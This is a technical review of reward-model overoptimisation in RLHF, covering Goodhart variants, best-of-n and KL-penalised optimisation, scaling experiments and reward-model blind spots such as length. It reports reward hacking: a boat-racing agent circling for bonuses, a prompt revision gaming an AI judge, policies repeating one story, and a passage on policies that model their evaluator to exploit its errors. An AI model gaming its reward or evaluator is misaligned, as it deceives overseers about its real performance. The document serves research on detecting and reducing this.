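As Gao and colleagues showed, independent normal noise reduces the gains from optimisation without reversing them. The reason takes only a few lines to derive. Let V be an output's true utility and U = V + Z its proxy score, where Z is noise with an average of zero. Suppose that V and Z are independent and normally distributed, and define

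k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

Now consider the quantity V − kU. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(Z)), which is zero by the definition of k. V − kU and U are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The average of V − kU is therefore the same whatever the score. Since U and V have the same average, rearranging gives the expected true utility of an output with score u:

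E[V | U = u] = E[V] + k(u − E[V])

Because k lies between 0 and 1, each extra point of score brings, on average, a fraction of a point of true utility. Suppose that true utility has a standard deviation of 10 and the noise a standard deviation of 5, so k = 0.8. On average, the best-scoring of 100 outputs then scores about 28 points above the mean, but its true utility is only about 22 points above the mean. For the best of 1,000, the score is about 36 points above the mean and true utility about 29. A fifth of the expected gain in score comes from noise in both cases, but more search still raises true utility on average. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overvalued the item.

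A higher score shifts the odds towards higher values of V, whatever the distribution of V, if the noise is independent of V and has a log-concave density, such as a normal or uniform density. Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common, is an exception.

Adding candidates can make the chosen output worse if the reward model's errors tend to be larger for worse outputs, even when the errors average zero for every output. Suppose one familiar output is worth 10 and the reward model scores it exactly. Several unfamiliar outputs are worth 5 each, and their scores contain independent normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. If the pool contains the familiar output and one unfamiliar output, the unfamiliar one scores higher 16% of the time, and the expected true utility of the winner is 9.2. With ten unfamiliar outputs, at least one outscores the familiar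 output 82% of the time, and the expected true utility falls to 5.9.

Unless the error has heavy tails, true utility can fall only if the error's size or direction depends on the output. The straight line has this kind of error because it always overrates the same three actions, and sampling them again does not average the error away.

### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines a set of possible outcomes when the error may depend on the goal. The paper models optimisation by keeping only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold towards the highest possible score.

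- No Goodhart: among the cases above the threshold, score and goal stay positively correlated, and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation shrinks to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average goal stays below some level that is short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average goal falls to its minimum.

The benign outcome occurs when the noise is normally distributed. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the correlation between score and true utility is 0.89 across all outputs, but about 0.34 among outputs that score at least five standard deviations above average. Within this top group, the score is a poor guide to which output is best, although the group as a whole is far better than average. A low correlation among top-scoring outputs is therefore not enough to show that optimisation has done harm.

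Majka and El-Mhamdi's main result for this case allows the goal G and the error ξ to be correlated, as long as they are jointly normal and G has the larger variance. For high thresholds m, the average goal is approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ))

If the covariance is zero, the fraction is k again. The fraction is negative only if the covariance is below −Var(G). This cannot happen when G has the larger variance, because the absolute value of a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations. Even without that assumption, a negative fraction would mean that proxy and goal were negatively correlated from the start. Jointly normal variables have the same linear relationship at every score, so the model cannot represent a proxy that works at ordinary scores and fails at high ones.

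Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise their result by saying that, when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence "does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". They prove this only for the normal case, and the hundred actions are a counterexample to the broader statement. Every quantity in that example is bounded, so the tails are as light as possible. Yet once the threshold passes the score of action 97, the average true utility is 0, its minimum, which is strong Goodhart. If the last three actions had a true utility of 60 instead, the average would settle at 60, well short of 97, which would be weak Goodhart.

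Their own case of strong Goodhart combines a goal that averages 1 with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In one version, the average goal falls to about 0.14 at a threshold of 10 and to about 0.003 at a threshold of 20. The heavy tail matters here, but so does the dependence between error and goal, because it makes the highest scores come from cases where the goal is small.

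### How often the curve can turn

These definitions describe the end of the process, but a developer choosing n needs to know what happens on the way. Rank the starting policy's outputs by proxy score, and let q be an output's position as a fraction, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let g(q) be the average true utility of outputs at that position. The kept output is at or below q only if all n draws are, which has probability qⁿ, so its position has density nqⁿ⁻¹. The expected true utility of best-of-n is therefore

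∫ g(q) n qⁿ⁻¹ dq, for q from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight moves towards q = 1, and the result depends more and more on how good the highest-scoring outputs are.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four shapes the resulting curve can take. True utility may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In a controlled test, they took 60,000 responses from a small language model to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the score rose. Under best-of-n, true reward rose and then fell, as it does with the hundred actions.

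They also claim to prove that the curve can turn at most once for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. That claim is too general. The function g(q) = q − q¹⁰ + q¹⁰⁰ meets both conditions, and its expected true utility is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100). This rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and rises again to 0.58 at n = 100, approaching 1 as n grows. The proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

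The claim does hold when g has a single peak or a single trough, as it does for the hundred actions, but developers rarely know the shape of g. A reward model might overrate two kinds of bad answer, one scoring fairly high and the other higher still, with good answers in between. True utility could then fall, recover and fall again as n increases, so a recovery at one value of n doesn't rule out another fall at larger values.

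### Splitting the reward into true and spurious parts

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the policy more smoothly than best-of-n does, but it can find the same errors. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward r as a mixture of an output's true acceptability q and a spurious feature s that people's choices happened to reward:

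r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches what people want. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ weights outputs by exp(r/τ), so outputs gain probability from both parts of the reward. The effect on quality depends on the average of exp((1 − α)s/τ) among outputs at each level of acceptability.

If s is independent of acceptability in the starting policy's outputs, this average is the same at every level and cancels out. The policy's quality is then exactly what an accurate reward would have produced with a larger penalty, τ/α. Like independent noise, the spurious part weakens the optimisation but does not reverse it. Optimisation does harm only if unacceptable outputs have unusually high values of s. As τ shrinks, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest values of s, so a few extreme outputs can dominate the average.

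Gans illustrates this with what the paper calls a two-point example, although it has three possible outputs. The reward uses α = 0.6.

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability starts at 0.743. Across the starting policy's outputs, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, so the reward would look trustworthy in a test. But the third output has a slightly higher reward than any other, so as τ approaches zero, the policy produces only that output and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

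Gans gives only the two ends of this process. Calculating the best policy for values of τ in between produces the familiar rise and fall:

| τ | Probability of the third output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

At first, optimisation mainly moves probability from the second output to the first, because the first has a reward 0.14 higher. The reward model ranks these two correctly, so results improve. It wrongly ranks the third output above the first, but only by 0.02, so this error has little effect until τ is very small, when results decline.

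### Errors that training reaches slowly

Gans's result describes the best policy for a given τ and assumes that training finds it. Under that assumption, a low starting probability offers little protection. If the third output's starting probability were one in a million instead of one in fifty, it would overtake the first at τ = 0.0015 instead of τ = 0.0063.

Actual training approaches the best policy gradually and may stop long before it gets there. Shang and colleagues analyse the path for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, where outputs share no features, an output's logit (the number that sets its relative probability) changes at a rate of

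output's current probability × (output's reward − average reward)

A rare output gains probability very slowly at first, even if the reward model greatly overrates it. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, then for a limited time, training on either one produces almost the same policy. They call such errors benign.

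To be "improbable enough", an output must start with a probability below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. If the outputs' feature vectors have a length of at most 1, each extra unit of time in the proof divides this limit by about 22,000. Outputs also share features, so training that favours one answer can favour similar answers that the policy has never produced. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. It supports the view that rare errors take time to matter, but it doesn't give a safe length for a real training run.

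The same rate explains how optimisation can stall. Suppose a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.6 and a starting probability of 30%, an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.181, and the mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 150 times as fast as the excellent one's. Once the policy produces the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.6, and the excellent answer is still so rare that its logit barely grows. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay near such a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time.

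They conclude that some errors help. A proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would keep the policy away from it, and true reward could rise faster than if the policy were trained on the true reward itself. An error can also slow progress without making true reward fall, if the proxy overrates a poor answer just enough to attract the policy for a while. Whether an error matters therefore depends on the starting policy and the training method as well as on the reward model.

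### Hackable and unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues look for proxies that are safe whatever path training takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set that scores higher on the proxy can't lower the true reward.

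"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen. Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

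The robot has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But if the set includes every stochastic policy (every way of choosing actions at random), an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. This remains true when the set is limited to stochastic policies that are nearly optimal.

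A proxy that ranks outcomes correctly can still misrank random choices between them, because expected reward is an average. Suppose outcome A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0, while the proxy scores them 10, 5 and 0. A gamble that gives A 55% of the time and C otherwise has an expected value of 5.5 on both measures, which is above B's proxy score but below its true worth. An optimiser using the proxy would therefore choose the gamble over B, even though B is better. To avoid every such reversal, a proxy would have to get the relative sizes of all the differences between outcomes right, as well as the outcomes' order.

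The example also shows how strict the definition is, because the proxy counts as hackable even though an optimiser that fully maximised it would always choose A, the best outcome. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with low proxy scores and high true reward, which a search for high proxy scores is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

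The impossibility result therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, but still allows guarantees about a particular search. Best-of-n with n from 1 to 64 produces a finite set of 64 policies. The straight-line proxy over the hundred actions is hackable on that set, because moving from n = 5 to n = 16 raises the proxy's value and lowers true utility, but it is unhackable if n is limited to 5 or less.

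### Blind search and policies that model the evaluator

All of these failures can occur when the optimiser has no information about the reward model's flaws, and Wahi argues that the same holds when a system automatically revises its prompts. In one case from Wahi's earlier work on a production system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

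A blind search is limited by how often it happens upon an error. An output with starting probability p appears at least once in n independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, about one in 16,000 sets of 64 draws will include it. Reinforcement learning also finds errors by chance, but each update builds on the last, so an exploit that began as a rare accident can become common.

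A policy that models its evaluator can seek out the evaluator's errors instead of finding them by chance. In the hundred-action example, best-of-5 selects a worthless action 14% of the time. A policy that had learned that the proxy is a rising straight line, and was aiming for a high score, would choose action 100 on its first attempt, so limiting n would offer no protection. Calculations based on starting probabilities would also be misleading if those probabilities came from an earlier version of the policy that had not learned this.

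Both processes lead to action 100, so the outputs alone may not reveal which one produced them. To tell them apart, one could replace the evaluator, describe the new one to the policy, and check its outputs before any retraining. A policy shaped only by past scores would tend to repeat the old exploit, while one that reasons about its evaluator could switch to a new exploit at once.

### When no bad action is within reach

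Optimising an imperfect proxy is harmless if every high-scoring action the optimiser can reach is also good. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each broken brick earns points. The score is an imperfect measure of good play because bricks further back earn more, so an agent may aim for them when a person would rather finish the round quickly. Even so, an agent trained to maximise the score learns to play well beyond human level. The agent can only move the paddle, and barring a bug in the program, no sequence of paddle movements earns a very high score through bad play.

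In a boat-racing game that Skalse and colleagues cite, the score was also a reasonable proxy for racing well, but the boat could leave the course and circle endlessly to collect bonus items. An agent trained on the score did this instead of finishing the race. The earlier agent's score was imperfect too, but that agent had no way to score highly while playing badly.

The hundred actions show the same contrast with the proxy held fixed. If we remove actions 98, 99 and 100 from the menu but leave the straight line unchanged, errors included, the action it scores highest is 97, which is also the best one available. The expected true utility of best-of-n then keeps rising towards 97 as n grows.

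This protection lasts only while the optimiser has few options. A language model can write almost any text, and one that also runs code or uses other tools has still more ways to get a high score. New abilities can therefore make an unchanged reward model unsafe to optimise.

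## Experiments on the size of the reward model

The hundred-action example lists the true utility of every action. Nobody has such a list for a language model's answers, and paying people to judge enough of them to plot a curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues, who published the first careful measurement of overoptimisation in 2022, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the true utility. They trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate it, optimised against each proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

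### The gold model and its proxies

All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained it on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They left out two smaller proxies because these barely beat guessing. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and most of the reinforcement learning used PPO without a KL penalty.

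One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy picked from ten answers, it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred answers, it chose one about a tornado full of debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the proxy score kept rising.

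### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Two formulas then fitted the average gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method and each proxy has its own α and β. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement, in gold score per unit of d, and β determines how quickly improvement turns into decline. For reinforcement learning, β multiplies log d instead of d, so returns diminish more slowly. The reinforcement learning formula implies infinitely fast improvement at the start, and the researchers do not expect it to hold there.

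They also relate the coefficients to the variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, with a slope greater than α, and they attribute the difference between this slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) If, for example, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 draws. Halving β doubles both the distance and the height of the peak, to d = 4 and a gold score of 1.6, but the KL divergence rises to 16, which takes about 24 million draws. A moderate improvement in the reward model can therefore mean that reaching the peak takes more draws than is practical.

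The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. If α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. The best-of-n coefficients varied roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed them by a similar amount. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, and only β depended on size. In these fits, reinforcement learning against a larger proxy kept producing gains for longer, but the initial gains were no greater.

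Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then accurately predicted new results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. The reinforcement-learning formula had an easier test, because the researchers had already seen the later parts of the runs when they chose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so a developer who sees only that score cannot use these curves to locate the peak.

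### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Above this threshold, every size improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster. However, larger proxies did not cross the threshold with much less data. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues suspected that the result was peculiar to their set-up.

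To see whether a larger policy exploits a proxy sooner, they optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. With only two policy sizes, they could easily have missed a trend.

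At any given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The policy stopped moving sooner, so the penalty helped the gold score no more than ending training early would have. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they derived a prediction from their formula. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so that each of k rounds moves the policy by d/k. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the total is

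R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add 2.5 to a gold score that would otherwise be 1.8. Retraining does not reduce the losses already included in α. The assumptions are optimistic. If every round could run to its own peak, k rounds would reach k times the best score of a single round, however large k was. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

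### Size and simplicity

A larger network can express more functions than a smaller one, but it also starts from a better language model and learns more from the same comparisons. At 90,000 comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter proxy probably has both less approximation error and less estimation error than a 3-million-parameter one, so the fall in β is not direct evidence that simpler reward models are easier to exploit.

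To isolate approximation error, an experimenter would have to train reward models of each size on more and more data until their loss stopped falling, then compare the remaining losses. Even those losses would include error from any detail that the network could represent but had not learned. Gao and colleagues found that every size above the threshold was still benefiting from more data, so part of the size effect could be estimation error.

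They also considered a simpler hypothesis, that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. They plotted each proxy's loss against the gold score of its best-of-1,000 answers and found what they called weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis is right, a developer can compensate for a small model with more data, at least until approximation error stops the loss from falling. It can't hold for every conceivable proxy, because the same average error can come from mistakes on ordinary outputs or on the highest-scoring ones. It may hold within one family of networks trained on one kind of data, because these tend to make errors on similar outputs.

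The gold model was also a GPT-3 network, only twice the size of the largest proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization (2023)*, which tested combinations of reward models in the same set-up, explains that researchers choose a much larger gold model to imitate human preferences too complex for any finite network to capture. The imitation is imperfect because a network can, by construction, compute the gold model's scores. The results also can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. For example, from 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy picked one about a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge answer.

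The experiment's labels also had no noise, whereas people disagree with each other and with themselves. Shared blind spots and noise-free labels both make the proxies look closer to the truth than real reward models are. The measured curves are therefore better evidence of the shape of overoptimisation than of how much optimisation a real reward model can withstand.

### Larger gold models and more data

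Aouad and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses in 2026. Their gold model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were from a different family, Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

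This peak grew in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 80.3% for a formula based on √M. The growth it describes is so slow that repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the number to about 1.2 billion. The exact shape is less certain, since a formula based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation.

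The researchers derive the limit by treating the true reward of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(2M)) above the mean. Even perfect use of the comparisons could not select a better answer. Under this assumption, comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer, so the choice of network does not matter. A real reward model generalises from one answer to another, well or badly. The good fit therefore shows how slowly the peak rises with more data, but not how much of the remaining error comes from the reward model being too simple.

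Label noise did not change the pattern much. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random with the Bradley-Terry formula, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels changed. The same formula still explained about 95% or 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of the reward model on a creative writing task. Each reward model was a judge, a language model that reads two stories and outputs which is better. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then used those judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. The policy repeatedly wrote two new stories, one of the smaller judges picked one, and a DPO update made the policy more likely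 to write stories like it.

Each policy received an Elo rating, as in chess, based on the gold judge's verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only a verdict, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for 8 billion and 1,630 for 14 billion. Increasing the judge's size therefore helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Across all policy sizes, a trend fitted to the results for these judges rises by 136 points with each doubling of judge size. On the usual Elo scale, a 136-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons. The trend was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning first, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did best, ahead of the 14-billion-parameter one.

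Larger policies reached higher gold ratings with verdict-only judges. With reasoning judges, the largest policy also had the highest peak gold rating, but larger policies peaked earlier. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence rather than by training step, so the results do not directly contradict each other. A larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, or it may find the judge's errors sooner.

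The gold judge was also fallible. In one setting with 4-billion-parameter models, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. The ratings compare one story with another, so a policy can earn a high rating by writing nearly the same story every time, although a reader of several stories would notice the repetition at once. The gold judge and the smaller judges also came from the same family, Qwen3, so they may well share blind spots, as in the GPT-3 experiment.

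### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods usually learn from a fixed set of comparisons and have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. An answer's implied score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such methods overoptimise anyway.

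"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" studies Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. It compares DPO with two variants that use different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset. With all three methods, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

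Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic curve in d, fitted about equally well. The experiments therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately and moved much further from its starting point under the same penalty. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues also found that answer length alone explained much more of the implied score for the smallest model than for the larger two. This is what one would expect if limited capacity pushes a model towards simple features. But correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation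 and may have made it worse.

In these methods, one network is both the policy and the implied reward model, so changing its size changes both. The results show that a larger network resisted over-optimisation better overall, but not whether this was because its scores were more accurate or because its behaviour as a policy was more stable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws (2026)*, a survey of how safety properties change with scale, cites both this result and the 2022 experiment as evidence that size helps. It also cites, as evidence on the other side, a finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards. These findings can all be true, because the first two concern improvements to the reward model, while the third concerns agents that are better at finding ways to exploit it.

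### Whether accuracy predicts robustness

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, and larger models are not always more accurate. *RM-R1 (2025)* notes that some reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outscore others from the same developers with 20 or 27 billion. Whether an accurate reward model is also safe to optimise matters more.

It would be if the proxy were simply the true utility plus independent normal noise. In that case the accuracy a determines k, the fraction of each extra point of score that is real:

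k = sin²(π(a − ½))

An accuracy of 75% would give k = 0.5, and 90% would give k = 0.90. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived an equivalent relationship, solved it numerically and compared it with experiments. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the policy's improvement under the proxy with its improvement under the gold model.

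More accurate proxies generally did better. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. But proxies of similar accuracy often gave quite different results, and some fell well away from the predicted curve. Further optimisation hardly lowered the gold score with one gold model, but with another it lowered the score under nearly every proxy.

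Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the test pairs set highly ranked answers against middling ones, and for best-of-n when they set middling answers against poor ones. This makes sense if stronger optimisation depends more on how well the proxy ranks the best answers. The ten models differed in how noisy their labels were, not in size, so the study is better evidence about noisy reward models than about simple ones.

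*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers that each model selected from 16 candidates. Best-of-16 is mild optimisation, so this is strong evidence that accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is under light optimisation pressure.

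Benchmark scores predicted results much less well for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 of the reward models. The policy began with an average of 54.1 across nine tasks. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised that average to around 60.3, the level a comparable policy reached with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, because they derived from a different base model from the policy's or had been trained on a different kind of prompt. An accurate reward model can therefore fail simply because the policy's answers are unlike those it learned to rank.

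Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. A reward model that scores three answers at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is as accurate as one that scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1, but gives the policy much less to learn from. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Scaling up all the scores does not help, because developers commonly normalise them. The variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the same reward model can improve one policy quickly and another very slowly.

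In the creative-writing experiments, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the reasoning judges reached lower peak gold ratings. This comparison may favour the verdict-only judges, because the gold judge also gave only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge, with 235 billion parameters, to compare 80 pairs of the resulting stories. It chose the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, which is too close to half to show which kind of judge trained better policies.

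A second comparison avoids the difference in format. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy with each version. The version saved after 250 steps produced a better policy than the one saved after 300, although it was less accurate (79.2% against 82.3%). They trained only one policy with each version, so the difference could be due to chance. But the direct alignment experiments gave similar results. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the accuracy of the implied scores and the win rate. For IPO, they found a weak relationship, which disappeared among models of the same size.

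*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with several incorrect ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while those of the original RewardBench correlated only weakly. Frick (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, describes a test that does not rely on a gold model. The researchers computed 12 accuracy-related metrics in 12 domains, trained policies with the reward models, and had people on a public platform vote on the results.

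Researchers could also measure overoptimisation directly and rank reward models by how little of it they show. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025) recommends using this measure as a tool for designing benchmarks, but not as the goal. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would never cause overoptimisation, because it would never change the policy.

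## Blind spots found in language reward models

Researchers find the answers that a reward model overrates by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length, and measuring how the score changes, or by optimising a policy against the reward model and reading its outputs. Accuracy figures and gold scores do not identify these answers. The features researchers find are usually sensible clues to quality. Longer, tidier and more agreeable answers are often better, but the reward model overrates answers that have these features without the quality.

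Such an error can have three causes, sometimes at once. The network may be unable to represent the exception, the training data may contain too few examples of it, or the raters may have preferred the flawed answer. Only the first is model insufficiency in the strict sense. If the same network ranks the exception correctly when trained on different data, it was able to represent the exception. If the raters preferred the flawed answer, even a perfect model of their choices would reward it.

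### Length

Longer answers tend to contain more information, but padding makes an answer longer without adding any. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent success of RLHF came from length. They trained Llama-7B reward models on three public datasets, then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, users of a technical forum ranked answers by voting. In RLCD, a language model wrote pairs of replies, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

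All three policies wrote longer answers and earned higher rewards. To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Answers in the same bin are nearly the same length, so almost none of the gain within a bin can come from length. On WebGPT, these within-bin gains made up only 2% of the total gain in reward.

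They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that used nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

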